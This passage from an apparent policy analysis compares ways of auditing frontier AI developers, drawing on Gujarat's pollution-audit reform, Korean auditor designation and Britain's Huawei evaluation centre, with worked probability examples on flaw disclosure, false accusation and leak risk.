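The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the changes probably depended on each other. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked the readings, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

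The repeat visits were a second audit of one reading in five. Gujarat therefore got some of what supporters of pairing want while repeating only part of the work, and without needing auditors from a rival state. The colleges audited a different class of plants, so they weren't competing for business with the auditors they checked.

South Korea's experience suggests that changing who chooses the auditor may not be enough to improve audits. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) studied companies for which regulators sometimes chose the auditor, and found no improvement in abnormal accruals, audit hours or the auditors' opinions when they did. Under a newer scheme, introduced in 2019, companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim link this scheme to better financial reporting, and a Korean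 study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* (2025), finds that it improved audits.

But auditors under the newer scheme also work longer hours and charge more. Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* reports that the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, though Korea also introduced standard audit hours in that period. The earlier scheme increased neither hours nor quality. Perhaps independence helps mainly when the auditor also does more work, which would fit the results from Gujarat, where the fee nearly doubled.

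The reform would be harder to copy for AI for three reasons. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. If only three organisations were qualified, a random draw would still give a developer its favourite a third of the time. An AI auditor would also need an assignment longer than a year to recover the cost of learning how the company works, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

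The colleges could also repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment. A second evaluator can repeat a test of an AI model, but there is no instrument for checking an opinion on whether the model might escape human control. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky where nobody can measure it, because they might learn to agree with whoever checks them.

A central fund wouldn't remove all of a developer's influence either. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, and this would still be true if someone else paid. The auditor would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or customers in high-risk sectors, but they don't recommend any of these yet. They wanted progress on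 alternatives by the end of 2026, and Anthropic still pays Accenture directly.

Companies in other industries also choose their own auditors. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles similarly concluded that auditors whom companies choose and pay can't vouch for carbon offsets, partly because they are unconsciously biased towards the client.

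### When the government controls the auditor

Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a nonprofit that partly funded the experiment, says it helped that industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed the old system wasn't working.

India's national rules of 2025 are weaker in two respects. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that they leave payment to later guidelines. And although the rules assign auditors at random, a government officer's report prevails if the officer and the auditor disagree, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval. A similar rule for AI would make the auditor independent of the company but let the government overrule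 findings that embarrassed a national champion.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and Gandhi, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors could audit governance and security under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this.

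Such staff would not need the company's money, but Chinese officials would probably trust them even less than they would trust a private American auditor. A reformed home auditor can therefore solve much of the problem of company influence but not that of national loyalty, which pairing addresses more directly.

### Four arrangements for an AI laboratory

The table compares four ways to audit an American developer, with China as the rival country. In the first, the "fund" is a central pool like Gujarat's. Developers pay into it but don't choose their auditor.

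| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can block a finding | Cost | What may leak to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reformed single auditor | The fund pays the home auditor | The home government, if it controls the fund | One properly paid audit, plus repeat checks | Little beyond the published report |
| Joint audit with one report | The fund pays the home auditor; China pays the foreign one | Either auditor, unless the report must include both opinions | Perhaps 10–30% more than one audit, as in France, plus extra security | Much of what either auditor sees, because each reviews the other's evidence |
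| Double audit with separate reports to each government | Each government pays its own auditor | Neither auditor can block the other, but each government can bury its own report | About twice the cost of one audit | Whatever the foreign auditor sees |
| Home auditor with a foreign observer | The fund pays the home auditor; China pays the observer | The home auditor, though the observer may notice | One audit, plus the observer's time | What the observer sees, including the home auditor's methods |

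The double audit is closest to the system in Argentina and Brazil, where two agencies reach separate conclusions. It avoids deadlock, but the laboratory has to answer many of the same questions twice. An observer is cheaper and would do no tests, but could, for example, attend the meeting where the home auditor first lists its findings, then check whether any are missing from the final report. However, a home auditor who wanted to hide a finding could leave it off the first list too.

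### Finding a flaw and reporting it

To compare these arrangements using invented numbers, suppose a model has one serious flaw. The home auditor has a 0.6 chance of finding it and, if it does, a 0.8 chance of reporting it. A foreign auditor with equal access is just as likely to find the flaw but, if it does, has only a 0.5 chance of publishing it. If the foreign auditor has limited access, its chance of finding the flaw falls to 0.2.

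| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance the flaw becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home auditor, unreformed | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Home auditor, reformed so that it always reports | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Joint audit, findings shared but both must sign | 0.84 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Double audit, foreign auditor has equal access | 1 − (0.52 × 0.7) | 0.64 |
| Double audit, foreign auditor has limited access | 1 − (0.52 × 0.9) | 0.53 |
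| Unreformed home auditor with an observer, who raises its chance of reporting to 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Reformed home auditor plus a foreign auditor with limited access | 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) | 0.64 |

The calculations assume that the two auditors succeed or fail independently, and that neither works less because the other is there. Shared blind spots or free-riding would reduce the benefit of the second auditor.

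With equal access, the double audit narrowly beats reform, but only if the foreign auditor publishes more than about 38 percent of its findings. The comparison assumes it publishes half. At 30 percent, the double audit's total would fall to 0.57, below reform's 0.60.

When the home auditor usually hides what it finds, fixing that should come before adding a foreign auditor, even though no real reform would be perfect. Judging by the particulate readings, Gujarat's auditors under the old rules reported at most about one violation in eight. If the home auditor were that unreliable, adding a foreign auditor with equal access would raise the total from about 0.07 to 0.35, while perfectly reforming the home auditor would raise it to 0.60. Gujarat's reform left about a fifth of the false reports in place.

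Pairing a reformed home auditor with a foreign auditor who has limited access works as well as pairing an unreformed home auditor with a foreign auditor who has equal access. The American government would presumably much prefer the first pairing, because China would see less.

### Deterrence and trust

The example starts with a flaw that already exists, so it leaves out deterrence. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up once they could expect accurate reports. An AI developer might likewise fix a flaw before the auditors arrived, so a better audit could work even if it found nothing.

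A foreign auditor could instead make record-keeping worse. Staff who expected a Chinese auditor to read their incident logs might write less down, which would make the home auditor's work harder too. If the home auditor's chance of finding the flaw fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the double audit with limited access would total 0.46, slightly worse than the home auditor alone.

The example also treats a published finding as equally useful to everyone. But officials in Beijing would be more likely to believe their own auditor, which could also tell them about findings it did not publish. With equal access, they would have a 0.6 chance of learning about the flaw from an auditor they trusted.

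Trust in an auditor is less useful when the auditor can see very little. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and their auditor never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the auditor finds nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 9 percent if it had equal access, but only to about 17 percent if it had limited access. Limited access protects American secrets, but it makes a clean result much less reassuring.

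### Withholding and false accusation

A foreign auditor might keep quiet about a flaw for reasons other than pleasing the company. China could use an undisclosed jailbreak or security weakness itself, or save the finding for a diplomatic dispute. It might also be content to let a competitor release a faulty product.

Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is an example of selective disclosure. Huawei owned a centre in Banbury that evaluated its products for British networks. The staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board that oversaw the Banbury centre, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair.

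The evaluators normally told the British government, the affected network operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* explains that they could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that Britain could protect itself first. They did so in 2019. This was a reasonable precaution, and Huawei eventually fixed the critical flaws found that year in its broadband equipment. But the company would struggle to tell whether a delay was meant to protect networks or to exploit the flaw.

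The Huawei centre is also weak evidence against the fear that auditors from a rival country would make false accusations. The evaluators found serious defects, and British officials could have won political support by blaming the Chinese state. But the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Britain's cyber security agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Every board member, including Huawei's representative, agreed to the report. Britain's restraint may have depended on the fact that its networks already used Huawei's equipment, which gave it a reason to want the defects fixed.

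A Chinese auditor at an American AI company would have less reason to avoid false alarms, because they could delay a competitor. Suppose 20 models in 100 have a serious flaw. A foreign auditor with limited access would find four of these flaws and publish two. If it also falsely accused 5 percent of the 80 sound models, four of its six public warnings would be wrong, and Americans would soon start to ignore the correct ones.

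The home auditor could expose some false accusations by repeating the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct factual errors and including their objections in the final record, without letting them control the conclusions. The governments could also agree that an accusation would not halt a release until someone had reproduced the result. This would reduce the incentive to make false accusations, but it would let a company release a dangerous model while the auditors argued.

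Withholding is harder to detect because the auditor may be the only one who knows what it found. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Flaws planted in AI models could test a foreign auditor this way, but an auditor who recognised the planted flaws could report all of them and still keep useful real ones secret.

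### The price of a leak

The harm from leaks could outweigh everything else in the comparison. Suppose again that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that a serious leak does as much harm as ten missed flaws. With equal access, the double audit exposes about 0.7 more flaws per 100 audits than reform does, but one serious leak in 1,400 audits would cancel that advantage. The double audit exposes about three more flaws per 100 audits than an unreformed home auditor does, and one serious leak in about 320 audits would cancel that advantage.

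Nobody knows the probability of a leak, and the harm depends on what the auditor sees. Leaking a model's weights could be far worse than missing ten flaws, while leaking one jailbreak might be no worse than missing one flaw. If a leak did only as much harm as one missed flaw, the double audit would still match reform if one audit in 140 led to a leak.
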